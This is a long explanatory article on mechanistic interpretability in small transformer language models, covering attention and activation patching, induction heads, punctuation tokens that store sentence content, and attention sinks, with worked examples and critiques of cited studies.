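# Unexpected internal strategies learned by small transformer language models

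## How a small transformer works and how researchers test what it computes

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes in text and produces a probability for every word or word piece that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the predictions are good. Because nobody writes the rules the model follows, the finished network comes with no description of its method. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that method from the parameters and the intermediate values computed as the model runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural study, which looks only at a model's inputs and outputs.

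Researchers who analyze small transformers often find that they use unexpected methods. For example, one model stores the content of a sentence at the full stop, and another adds numbers using rotations around a circle. "Small" models range from toy networks with one or two layers to models with a few hundred million parameters. They are far smaller than GPT-3, a 2020 model with 96 layers, and smaller still relative to current systems, but they have the same basic parts.

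### One sentence through the model

Take the text "The film was great. I felt very". The model reads it as eight tokens, seven words and a full stop. (A token can also be a piece of a word.) A lookup table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and the model adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream: a running vector at each token position, to which every later part of the model adds its output. After $L$ layers the stream is

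$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(\text{attention output}_\ell + \text{MLP output}_\ell\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting value. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. A model with no layers at all could still learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", because the embedding of the current token would go straight to the output. It could learn nothing that depends on earlier words.

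Attention heads bring in the earlier words. A head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. At each position $i$ it multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, glosses these as a request, an address and the stored content. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

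$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{r \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d}\right)},$$

and the head adds $W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at position $i$, where $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix. The number $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with the size of the head. The sums run only over $j \le i$, so no position receives anything from tokens that come after it.

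The exponential-and-divide step is the softmax function. It makes every weight positive, and the weights sum to one because each numerator is divided by the total of all the numerators. The head's output is therefore a weighted average of values, which keeps its size in check however long the text is. The head must also distribute all of its weight among the tokens, even when every score is low. For example, if the scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering every score by ten leaves these weights unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter.

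In the film sentence, a head at "very" might put most of its weight on "great" and add something like "positive" to the stream at "very". The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices separately determine what it adds to the stream from there.

The MLP, which comes after attention, is a layer of neurons that processes each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues said they had much less success understanding MLPs than heads. As a result, the mechanisms that are well explained tend to be those that heads carry out.

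In GPT-style models, LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size before each of these parts uses it, so a component's effect depends on the size of its contribution relative to everything else in the stream. This means that the contributions do not strictly add as described above. In practice, researchers treat the scaling factor as fixed for a given input and add the contributions anyway, an approximation that Barez and colleagues consider good.

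At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the final stream at "very" into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A last softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities, so if the logit of "happy" is 3 higher than that of "sad", the model gives "happy" $e^3$ (about 20) times as much probability as "sad".

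### The models researchers choose

Researchers most often study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters (papers that leave out the embedding tables give 85 million), 12 layers with 12 heads each, and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. It is public and takes little computing power to run, but it can handle real language. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested it on 100,000 unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and 99.3 per cent of the time it gave the right name (here, Mary) a higher probability than the other name. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that TransformerLens, a software library first developed by the researcher Neel Nanda, lets people test hypotheses on such models quickly and without large computing infrastructure.

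EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained the Pythia models in a range of sizes on the same data and published snapshots taken during training. A researcher who finds a mechanism in one Pythia model can check whether larger ones share it and when in training it appeared.

Researchers train some small transformers, with four layers or fewer, solely to study how they work, and sometimes leave out the MLPs. In a model with one or two attention layers, they can multiply the matrices together and write out every path from input token to output logit, which is impractical in a deep model.

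Toy models learn a single task, such as adding numbers or finding a path through a tree. Researchers know the right answer for every input and can train dozens of copies to check whether the results agree. For instance, *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) analyses 50 small transformers that predict an elliptic curve's rank from a list of numbers indexed by primes. However, toy models may differ from full language models in architecture, training objective and data as well as in size, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes. A result in one kind of model can therefore, at most, suggest what to look for in the other.

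### Reading a model and intervening in it

Suppose a researcher suspects that the film sentence's positive tone is present in the stream at "very". The quickest check is a probe. The researcher collects stream vectors from many positive and negative sentences and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends probes only for generating hypotheses.

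Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap in Gemma-2-9B, which has nine billion parameters and is far larger than the models discussed so far. They took a probe for truth and split the model's internal activity into thousands of candidate features. Then they ranked the features twice, once by how closely each lined up with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to it. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer for 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random sets flipped 1 per cent.

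Two other reading methods use the unembedding. The logit lens applies the final LayerNorm and the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, which shows which next token scores highest at that depth. Direct logit attribution does the same for one component at a time. Because the stream is a sum, the final logit difference between "happy" and "sad" splits into a contribution from each head and each MLP, if the LayerNorm scaling is treated as fixed. In the elliptic-curve models, the second layer's MLP contributed 7.5 times as much on average as an individual head. The method leaves out any effect a component has through later layers.

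All of these are observations of a model running undisturbed. Researchers can also observe where a head attends, but this can mislead. In one of the elliptic-curve models, the primes that received the most attention were not the ones that mattered most when the researchers intervened.

Ablation, the simplest intervention, removes a component's contribution to see how the output changes. Setting the contribution to zero is crude because later parts of the model may rely on its usual average as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name the head was carrying while keeping the information that it was a name.

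Activation patching is more precise. Instead of removing a value, the researcher replaces it with the value from a run on another input.

### A patching experiment with invented numbers

The second input is "The film was terrible. I felt very". It has "terrible" where the first has "great", and both have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used pairs like this on GPT-2 and Pythia models in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. The researcher runs the model on the "great" text and saves every internal value, then runs it on the "terrible" text. The researcher then repeats the "terrible" run, but replaces the output of a single head at "very" with the one saved from the "great" run.

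| Run | Logit of "happy" | Logit of "sad" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" text | 15.0 | 12.0 | +3.0 |
| "terrible" text | 12.5 | 14.5 | −2.0 |
| "terrible" text with one head's output from the "great" run | 14.0 | 13.0 | +1.0 |

The one-word change cost the model 5 points of logit difference, and the patch restored 3 of them:

$$\frac{1.0 - (-2.0)}{3.0 - (-2.0)} = 0.6.$$

A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference. As a control, patching any value at the token "film" must give exactly 0, because "film" comes before the word that changed and the model passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

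Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, putting the head's output from the "terrible" run into the "great" run. Suppose the difference drops only from 3.0 to 2.5. This is compatible with the earlier result because the two directions test different things. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that patching from the intact run into the altered one tests whether a value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary. Here the head's output restores most of the difference on its own, but the model hardly needs it, probably because another component carries the same information. If the behaviour instead required two components working together, restoring either one alone would have little effect, but corrupting either one would have a large effect.

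Researchers measure logits rather than probabilities because components add to logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also prefer the logit difference, partly because it can reveal components that make the right answer less likely. However, a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so seem to restore the right answer, which is why the table lists both logits. In the example, the logit for "happy" rose and the logit for "sad" fell.

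The second text determines what the experiment can find. Swapping "great" for "terrible" reveals components that handle the difference between praise and blame, but not what makes the model predict a word for a feeling after "I felt very", because such a word fits in both texts.

Probes, logit lens readings and attention patterns provide only correlational evidence that something inside the model accompanies a behaviour. Ablation and patching provide causal evidence because they change the model's internals and measure the effect on its behaviour, but this evidence covers only the inputs tested, and both methods have their own pitfalls.

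### Induction heads

A circuit is the subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. The best-known circuit uses just two attention heads to continue repeated text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model with this circuit tends to continue with "sat". Elhage and colleagues worked out how two-layer models without MLPs do this.

A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the residual stream at the first "sat" now holds the information that "cat" came just before. At the second "cat", a head in the second layer, called the induction head, produces a query that matches keys of the form "preceded by cat". The first "sat" has such a key, so the induction head gives it most of the attention weight and raises the logit for "sat". One-layer models don't develop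 induction heads because the shift by one position has to happen in an earlier layer.

One-layer models copy more crudely, through fixed associations between an earlier word, the current word and the next. If a single head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, an error that would be baffling to someone who didn't know the mechanism. Induction heads don't depend on such associations. When the researchers tested some on random tokens repeated three times, text unlike anything in training, the heads still attended to the right places.

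In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined an induction head as an attention head that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). They argued that such heads may account for most in-context learning, meaning the way a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text. Their study covered 34 transformers and more than 50,000 head ablations. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only correlational for large models.

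*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing all induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters cut their predictions of synthetic sequences to chance level, while zeroing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. This is good causal evidence for one artificial task, but it doesn't settle how much of in-context learning on ordinary text the heads explain. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

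### What counts as unexpected

In the cases below, a mechanism is unexpected if it differs from what a competent observer would have guessed from the model's behaviour, or from what the researchers first proposed. The induction head is a borderline case, because a programmer writing a routine to continue repeated sequences might well come up with the same method of finding the last occurrence of the current item and taking the item after it.

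GPT-2 small's use of its induction heads is a clearer example. In the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found that induction heads were active at the second "John", and that their output mainly signaled that the name had occurred before and where. Researchers could not have predicted this role just from knowing what the heads do on repeated text.

Any such judgement is prone to hindsight bias, because a mechanism tends to look obvious once somebody has explained it. It helps when a paper records the first guess, as Tigges and colleagues did for film reviews. Their naive hypothesis was that heads at the final token attend directly to the emotionally loaded words and map positive words to a positive answer. GPT-2 small does that, but it also passes some of the sentiment information through words that carry no emotion.

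## Punctuation marks that carry the content of a sentence

A typical film-review prompt from Tigges and colleagues is "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". If their naive hypothesis were complete, the last token would get the negative tone directly from "horrible" and "hated", and the comma, the full stop and the second "movie" would not contribute.

The second route runs through a summary token, which has little meaning of its own. Some heads collect the sentiment at this token, and later heads read it from there. The researchers found summary tokens in two models, each doing a different task. In GPT-2 small, the summary token was the noun "movie". All of their results on commas and full stops come from Pythia-2.8b, which has more than twenty times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

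### Measuring sentiment at a single token

To follow sentiment through a text, the researchers needed a way to measure it at each token. They filled the film template with positive and negative adjectives, recorded the residual stream at each adjective, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$d = \bar{a}_{\text{positive}} - \bar{a}_{\text{negative}}.$$

The vector $d$ is a direction in the space of possible stream values. When $d$ is scaled to length one, its dot product with the stream at any token is high for praise and low for blame.

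They also used four other methods to find a direction, including one that sorts the vectors into two clusters without using labels for which adjectives are positive. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated). A random direction had a similarity below 0.03 with each of them.

The measure also responds to context. In 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the researchers compared the reading at the negated word in layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 small. The reading changed sign in 78 to 100 per cent of the examples, depending on which of the five directions they used.

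To test whether the model uses this direction, they patched the stream along $d$ only. If $o$ is the original value and $o'$ the value from a text with the opposite sentiment, the patched value is

$$o - (o \cdot d)\,d + (o' \cdot d)\,d,$$

which leaves everything at right angles to $d$ alone. They tried this in Pythia-1.4b on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews. The best direction flipped 53.5 per cent of the model's answers, the other four flipped 12 to 17 per cent, and a random one flipped 0.6 per cent. The winner came from distributed alignment search, a method that trains the direction to have as large an effect on the answer as possible. Tigges and colleagues warn that it can overfit. All five results are far above the random control, so the direction does matter to the model, but how much it seems to matter depends heavily on how one looks for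 it.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, revisited the idea in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. They used 3,536 short texts in which the same event turns out well or badly while the tone or the intended reader varies. They computed a sentiment direction from some of the events, and the average good-minus-bad difference on the remaining events pointed in almost the same direction (median cosine 0.95 to 0.98). But for an individual pair of texts, the sentiment direction captured only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of the difference. Part of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience. A shared sentiment direction therefore exists in newer models too, but removing only this direction may leave much sentiment-related information behind.

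### The word "movie" in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues traced the film-review circuit backward from the answer using path patching. This is a form of activation patching that replaces a component's output only where it feeds into one chosen later component, so it tests a single connection. They found nine heads, named here by layer and number, both counted from zero:

| What the heads do | Heads |
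|---|---|
| Attend from the second "movie" to the adjective and verb, and write sentiment at "movie" | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 |
| Attend from the last token to "movie" | 8.5, 9.10 |
| Attend from the last token to both "movie" and the emotive words | 9.2 |
| Attend from the last token to the emotive words | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 |

The bottom row shows the naive hypothesis. The heads in the top row are surprising because they act one token before the end of the prompt, at a word that is the same in every review.

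The evidence for the route through "movie" is that patching the output of heads 7.1 and 7.5, as received by heads 8.5 and 9.2, shifted the logit difference by 7 and 4 per cent respectively. Doing the same at other positions had no comparable effect. These shifts are small compared with the effect of patching the circuit at the adjective and verb, which cut the logit difference by 75 per cent and flipped 97 per cent of the answers. On this task, GPT-2 small mostly uses the mechanism the researchers first guessed, and the summary at "movie" plays a small part.

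Storing a summary at the word "movie" is also not very strange, because the word names the thing under review and a person taking notes might well write the verdict next to it. A comma is a less obvious place to store one.

### Commas and full stops in Pythia-2.8b

In the second task, one person hates parties and another loves them. Both get an invitation to a gala, and the prompt ends with, for example, "Jack feels very". The researchers measured the difference between the logits of "excited" and "nervous". Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model they found that could do this. The task is harder than the film reviews because the model has to connect each preference with the right person. The prompt contains both "loves" and "hates", so a head that only picks up emotive words gets contradictory answers.

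The five heads with the largest effect on the answer attended mainly from "very" to the two tokens before it, the repeated name and "feels". At those two tokens, the heads bringing in information attended most to the comma right after the relevant person's preference ("Jack loves parties,"). So one route carries information from the phrase to its comma, then to the repeated "Jack" and "feels", and then to the last token, "very". Several heads work on both the second and third steps, and head 12.17 is by far the most important of those that work only on the second. The researchers did not fully trace how the preference reaches the comma.

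Attention to a comma does not show that the comma holds useful information, so researchers tested this by patching. They ran the model on a prompt with the preferences reversed, saved the value vectors (the content that attention heads would take from each token), and inserted some of them into the original run.

| Value vectors replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Preference phrases and their commas | −75% |
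| Phrases only, commas keep their original values | −38% |
| The two commas only | −37% |

Two commas had as much effect as all the words before them. The two partial effects add up to the full effect, as one would expect if the phrases and the commas each supply a separate share of the information.

The researchers froze the attention weights during these experiments because the model could otherwise stop attending to the altered commas. Every head therefore kept attending where it had in the original run. Freezing the weights could exaggerate how much the model needs the commas, since a model free to adjust could perhaps get the preference from the verb instead. The experiment measures how much of the answer passes through the commas when the model runs normally, which is the right thing to measure for the claim that the model *uses* commas as storage. It leaves open how well the model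 would manage without them.

Next, the researchers put a full stop after each preference and moved the preferences further from the end of the prompt by inserting irrelevant text about hats and bicycles. With no filler, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 filler tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22, at which point the full stops mattered more than the phrases they summarised.

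I would not rely heavily on this trend, because it rests on four distances and a ratio can rise when the phrases matter less, even if the full stops matter no more than before. The starting point is also puzzling, since the corresponding ratio for the commas was about 0.97 (37 divided by 38) with no filler. The kind of mark or the wording of the prompt therefore seems to make a large difference by itself. Tigges and colleagues call the experiment a first step and suggest that summaries may become more important as models handle longer texts.

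### Removing sentiment from the commas in real reviews

Both tasks so far use a fixed template. To test natural text, the researchers gave Pythia-2.8b reviews from the Treebank, each followed by "Review Sentiment:", and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent.

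| Intervention | Accuracy lost (points) | Logit difference lost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 38 | 71% |
| Remove random directions at every token | under 1 | under 1% |
| Remove the sentiment direction at commas only | 18 | 18% |
| Replace everything at each comma with the average comma | 19 | 17% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for the same experiment, 76 and 36 per cent, because it counts only accuracy above chance. Guessing between two answers gives 50 per cent, so the model had 50 points to lose:

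$$\frac{100 - 62}{100 - 50} = 76\%, \qquad \frac{18}{100 - 50} = 36\%.$$

Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the direction's contribution to accuracy (18 out of 38) passes through the commas. Measured by logit difference, the share is only a quarter (18 out of 71). Accuracy changes only when an answer flips, so it depends a lot on how many answers were already close to flipping. A fairer summary is that between a quarter and a half of the direction's effect passes through the commas.

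This is still a large effect for commas in ordinary sentences, where nobody arranged for them to follow the emotive phrases as they do in the template. The last row also helps with the worry about overfitting, because it doesn't depend on a trained direction. It shows that erasing a comma completely hurts performance about as much as removing only its sentiment, so sentiment is nearly all that the commas contribute to this task.

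### Logic puzzles: necessary and sufficient punctuation

Sentiment can be stored as roughly one number, but a fact such as "Harry is tall" takes more information. Chauhan and Geiger (2024), in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on RuleTaker, a dataset of short logic puzzles. They found that the model collects crucial information about whole sentences and rules at the full stops.

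*Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to three models: GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). The models had to answer True, False or Unknown to puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They scored 27 to 45 per cent before further training and 93 to 96 per cent after it, so the findings concern models specialised for this one task.

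The researchers ran two opposite tests at each layer. In the necessity test, they set the residual stream to zero only at the punctuation marks and checked whether accuracy collapsed. In the sufficiency test, they set it to zero everywhere except at the punctuation marks and checked whether accuracy survived. Running both tests guards against self-repair, in which later layers make up for a missing piece and so make it look unimportant in the necessity test.

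| Model | Layers where full stops and question mark are sufficient | Layers where they are both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | first and last | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 12, 15 and 17 | none |

When the researchers tested the two kinds of mark separately in GPT-2, they found that most of the effect came from the question mark. It was both necessary and sufficient by itself in layer 4 and in layers 7 to 11. The full stops were necessary in layers 0 to 4, but not sufficient in any of them. The GPT-2 result therefore supports the summary idea less strongly than it seems to, even though almost all of the text can be removed after layer 7 without much harm.

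The question mark may matter in late layers simply because it is the last token. The sample puzzles end with one, and GPT-style models normally produce their answer from the last token. Chauhan and colleagues do not say which token supplied the answer in their experiments. If it was the question mark, the final-layer result is guaranteed. No attention step remains after that layer, so zeroing the other tokens cannot affect the answer, while zeroing the question mark must destroy it. The results for layers 7 to 10 are not guaranteed, because later heads could still move information from other tokens. But they may only show that the last token contains the information needed for the answer by layer 7, which has to happen at some layer in any model that answers correctly. I don't think the "five of twelve" figure should count as evidence that GPT-2 stores sentences on punctuation.

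This objection doesn't apply to the full stops, because the answer does not come from them. But it is unclear why GPT-2 stayed accurate when everything in the prompt except the full stops was zeroed in layer 7. Information in GPT-2 moves only forward, so a full stop after a fact can't hold anything about a later question, and the zeroing should have erased the question. Perhaps some prompts had a full stop after the question, or perhaps many of the answers can be guessed from the facts and rules alone. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that layer 7 transfers information from the full stops to the question mark, but this doesn't explain how GPT-2 could still answer correctly if the question was erased.

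### Is zeroing a fair test?

Zeroing is a crude form of ablation. The zeros might disrupt later layers and make accuracy collapse even if the punctuation held no information. This concern applies especially to full stops, which often act as attention sinks (covered in a later section). These positions receive much attention whatever they contain, so zeroing them could disrupt many attention heads at once.

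The sufficiency test is less vulnerable, because strange inputs can easily make a working model fail but are unlikely to make it answer logic puzzles correctly by accident. Oddly, though, in layer 4 of GPT-2, keeping only the question mark gave high accuracy, while keeping the question mark and everything else except the full stops gave low accuracy. The researchers guessed that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark, and tested this by leaving the full stops at zero and restoring different fractions of the other tokens. Accuracy was high with one in 15 restored and fell as they restored more. This fits the guess, but it also means that whether a token is sufficient in these experiments can depend on the other tokens being set to zero.

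A more basic limitation is that Chauhan and colleagues zeroed only punctuation, so it is unknown whether zeroing the same number of nouns or verbs would have done as much damage.

Their other experiment uses an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a follow-up question, instead of setting values to zero. The researchers ran the model on one set of facts starting with "Dave is nice." and another starting with "Ben is purple." They replaced the stream value at the first full stop in the first run with the one from the second, then asked "Is Ben purple?" The first text doesn't mention Ben, so if the model answers as though it had read the second text, the full stop must have carried the fact.

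In GPT-2 the success rate peaked at layer 4. DeepSeek's was a little above 20 per cent in the early layers, jumped to about 60 per cent at layer 4 and fell back to 20. The intervention had little effect in Gemma. The researchers also swapped the words of the first sentence while leaving its full stop in place. This worked well in the earliest layers and then stopped working, and in GPT-2 and DeepSeek the decline coincided with the peak for the full stop. So the fact seems to be stored at its own words at first and to move to the full stop by about layer 4. The success rate at the full stop then falls as well, presumably because the information has already reached later tokens.

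This is the best evidence that full stops hold factual content, and it changes how the models compare. DeepSeek looks much like Gemma on the zeroing tests, with one layer out of 24 compared with none for Gemma, but it looks more like GPT-2 on the interchange test.

The pattern may not hold for all kinds of content. When the researchers swapped the conclusion of an "if … then" rule in GPT-2, the model adopted the new conclusion about half the time in the first layer but only about 5 per cent of the time by layer 6. In a rule of the form "All blue things are nice", swapping "nice" for another word still worked at least 40 per cent of the time at every layer, in all three models. Taken at face value, the models go back to the original word throughout. (With three possible answers, some of that 40 per cent could be luck.)

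### Why the three models differ

Chauhan and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why Gemma does not depend on punctuation. The first is that Gemma learned partly by imitating a larger model (distillation). The second is the context window, the longest text a model can take in. They suggest that models with shorter windows compress more, and they rank GPT-2's window as the shortest, followed by DeepSeek's and then Gemma's. But their own comparison of the models lists windows of about 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 16,000 for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma, so by this explanation DeepSeek should have depended on punctuation least.

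The window explanation also suggests the opposite trend from the Pythia results, where summaries became more important with distance and Tigges and colleagues expected longer contexts to strengthen the effect. Both could be right, since the Pythia results concern the text given to the model, while the window explanation concerns the range of texts it was trained to handle. No experiment has separated the two effects.

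Differences in training could also matter. The researchers adjusted all of GPT-2's parameters when training it on the puzzles. For DeepSeek and Gemma they used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. GPT-2 therefore had far more freedom to develop a new way of storing facts for this task. Retraining GPT-2 with LoRA and repeating the tests would show how much of the contrast comes from the training method.

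### Deleting the punctuation from the text

All the experiments above alter a model's internal values. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, also tried simply deleting the tokens from the text. Before doing so, they measured how much information each token's internal vectors carry about the preceding text. They combined a token's vectors from all layers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from the result. Across several sizes of OPT, Phi and Llama models, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns.

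Probing doesn't show that the model uses the information. The information may also be harder to decode from a noun's vectors because they have to represent the noun as well, while a comma has little meaning of its own to represent.

The researchers ran the deletion test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on BABILong, in which the relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. They deleted the punctuation, the stopwords (common words such as "the", "and" and "in"), or both. In another condition, GPT-4o deleted only the stopwords and punctuation marks it classified as unnecessary for the meaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

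| Test and model | Full text | No punctuation | No stopwords | Neither | GPT-4o's selection deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 37.7 |
| MMLU, Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| MMLU, Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 36.5 | 35.1 | 40.3 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
| BABILong, Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 37.7 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
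| BABILong, Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| BABILong, Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| BABILong, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 30.8 |

Removing the punctuation lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.4 points on the exam questions and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on the long texts. The larger loss on long texts is consistent with the distance experiment in Pythia, but there are more ordinary explanations. Sentence boundaries help any reader tell where one fact ends and the next begins, and text without punctuation is unlike most of what the models saw in training. Ordinary explanations apply even more to removing stopwords, because "in" and "on" often matter to the meaning.

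GPT-4o was supposed to select only tokens that could be deleted without changing the meaning, and accuracy still fell in every row. But deleting these tokens leaves strange text, which may itself lower accuracy. On BABILong, deleting only the "safe" tokens also hurt two models slightly more than deleting all stopwords and punctuation (31.2 against 31.4 for Mistral, 30.8 against 32.2 for Qwen). If the damage came from losing places where the models store context, deleting fewer of them should hurt less. Razzhigaev and colleagues take their results as a sign that models keep context on minor tokens. The deletion test is compatible with this, but I think it adds little to the evidence from patching, which leaves the text intact.

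### How much a full stop can hold

One advantage of storing a sentence's content at the full stop is that this is the earliest position where the whole sentence is available, as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They analysed the vectors at full stops in large language models, including GPT-2-XL and Pythia-12b, which are relatives of the two models that Tigges and colleagues studied.

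Their question was whether such a vector records who did what to whom. A plain sum of word vectors could not, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would give the same total. McCoy and colleagues instead approximated each vector by

$$W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b,$$

where $f_i$ represents a word and $r_i$ its role, such as subject or object. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which ties the word to its role. $W$ and $b$ are learned and convert the total into a vector of the right size. When the researchers substituted these approximations for the networks' own vectors, the networks' behaviour changed little or not at all. They could also edit the structure. After they moved "clever" from one role to another, a network given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as though the lawyer were the clever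 one.

If a full stop can hold this much information, the comma results in Pythia look like a simple case of something more general. But McCoy and colleagues studied how the vectors encode a sentence, not whether models rely on full stops more than on other tokens, so their results don't settle the disagreement between the GPT-2 and Gemma results. Models can also store information on tokens other than punctuation. A small model trained to find paths through trees, covered later, keeps intermediate results on tokens unrelated to sentence boundaries.

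Engineers have also built summary tokens on purpose. *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (2025) describes a model trained to compress each sentence into a few extra tokens. One benchmark lists example questions with their labels, and adding a full stop after each label nearly doubled the model's score. Without the full stop, the model stored each label together with the next question.

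## Attention concentrated on the first token

Commas and full stops attract attention and can hold useful information. The first token of a text attracts far more attention, but most heads get almost nothing from it. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that heads in most layers of GPT-2 small gave the first position 56 per cent of their attention on average, compared with about 3 per cent if attention were split evenly over the available tokens.

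The first position acts as an attention sink, whatever token is there. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30 per cent of its attention on average. By that measure, 77 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 XL and 99 per cent of those in Llama-3-8B had one. On sequences of random tokens, the figures were still 70 and 91 per cent. Sinks appeared even in Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters.

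This concentration of attention isn't visible in a model's predictions, but the predictions can depend on keeping the first few tokens in memory. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on models that generate long texts while keeping only recent tokens in memory. The models' predictions collapsed as soon as the first few tokens dropped out of memory, and recovered when the researchers kept the first four.

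### How a head does nothing

The most common explanation is the no-op account, named after the programming instruction that does nothing ("no operation"). Many heads are useful at only a few positions in a text, and everywhere else they would do best to add nothing to the residual stream. But softmax makes a head distribute all of its weight, so it can't switch off. Its output, a weighted average of value vectors, can still be close to zero if the values cancel out, or if nearly all the weight goes to a position whose value vector is very short. According to the no-op account, training gives the first position such a vector.

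For example, suppose a text has three tokens and a head's value vectors for them are (0.1, 0), (3, 1) and (−1, 4).

| Situation | Scores | Weights | Output | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant, no sink | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0.70, 1.67) | 1.81 |
| Nothing relevant, sink at first token | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | (0.11, 0.03) | 0.12 |
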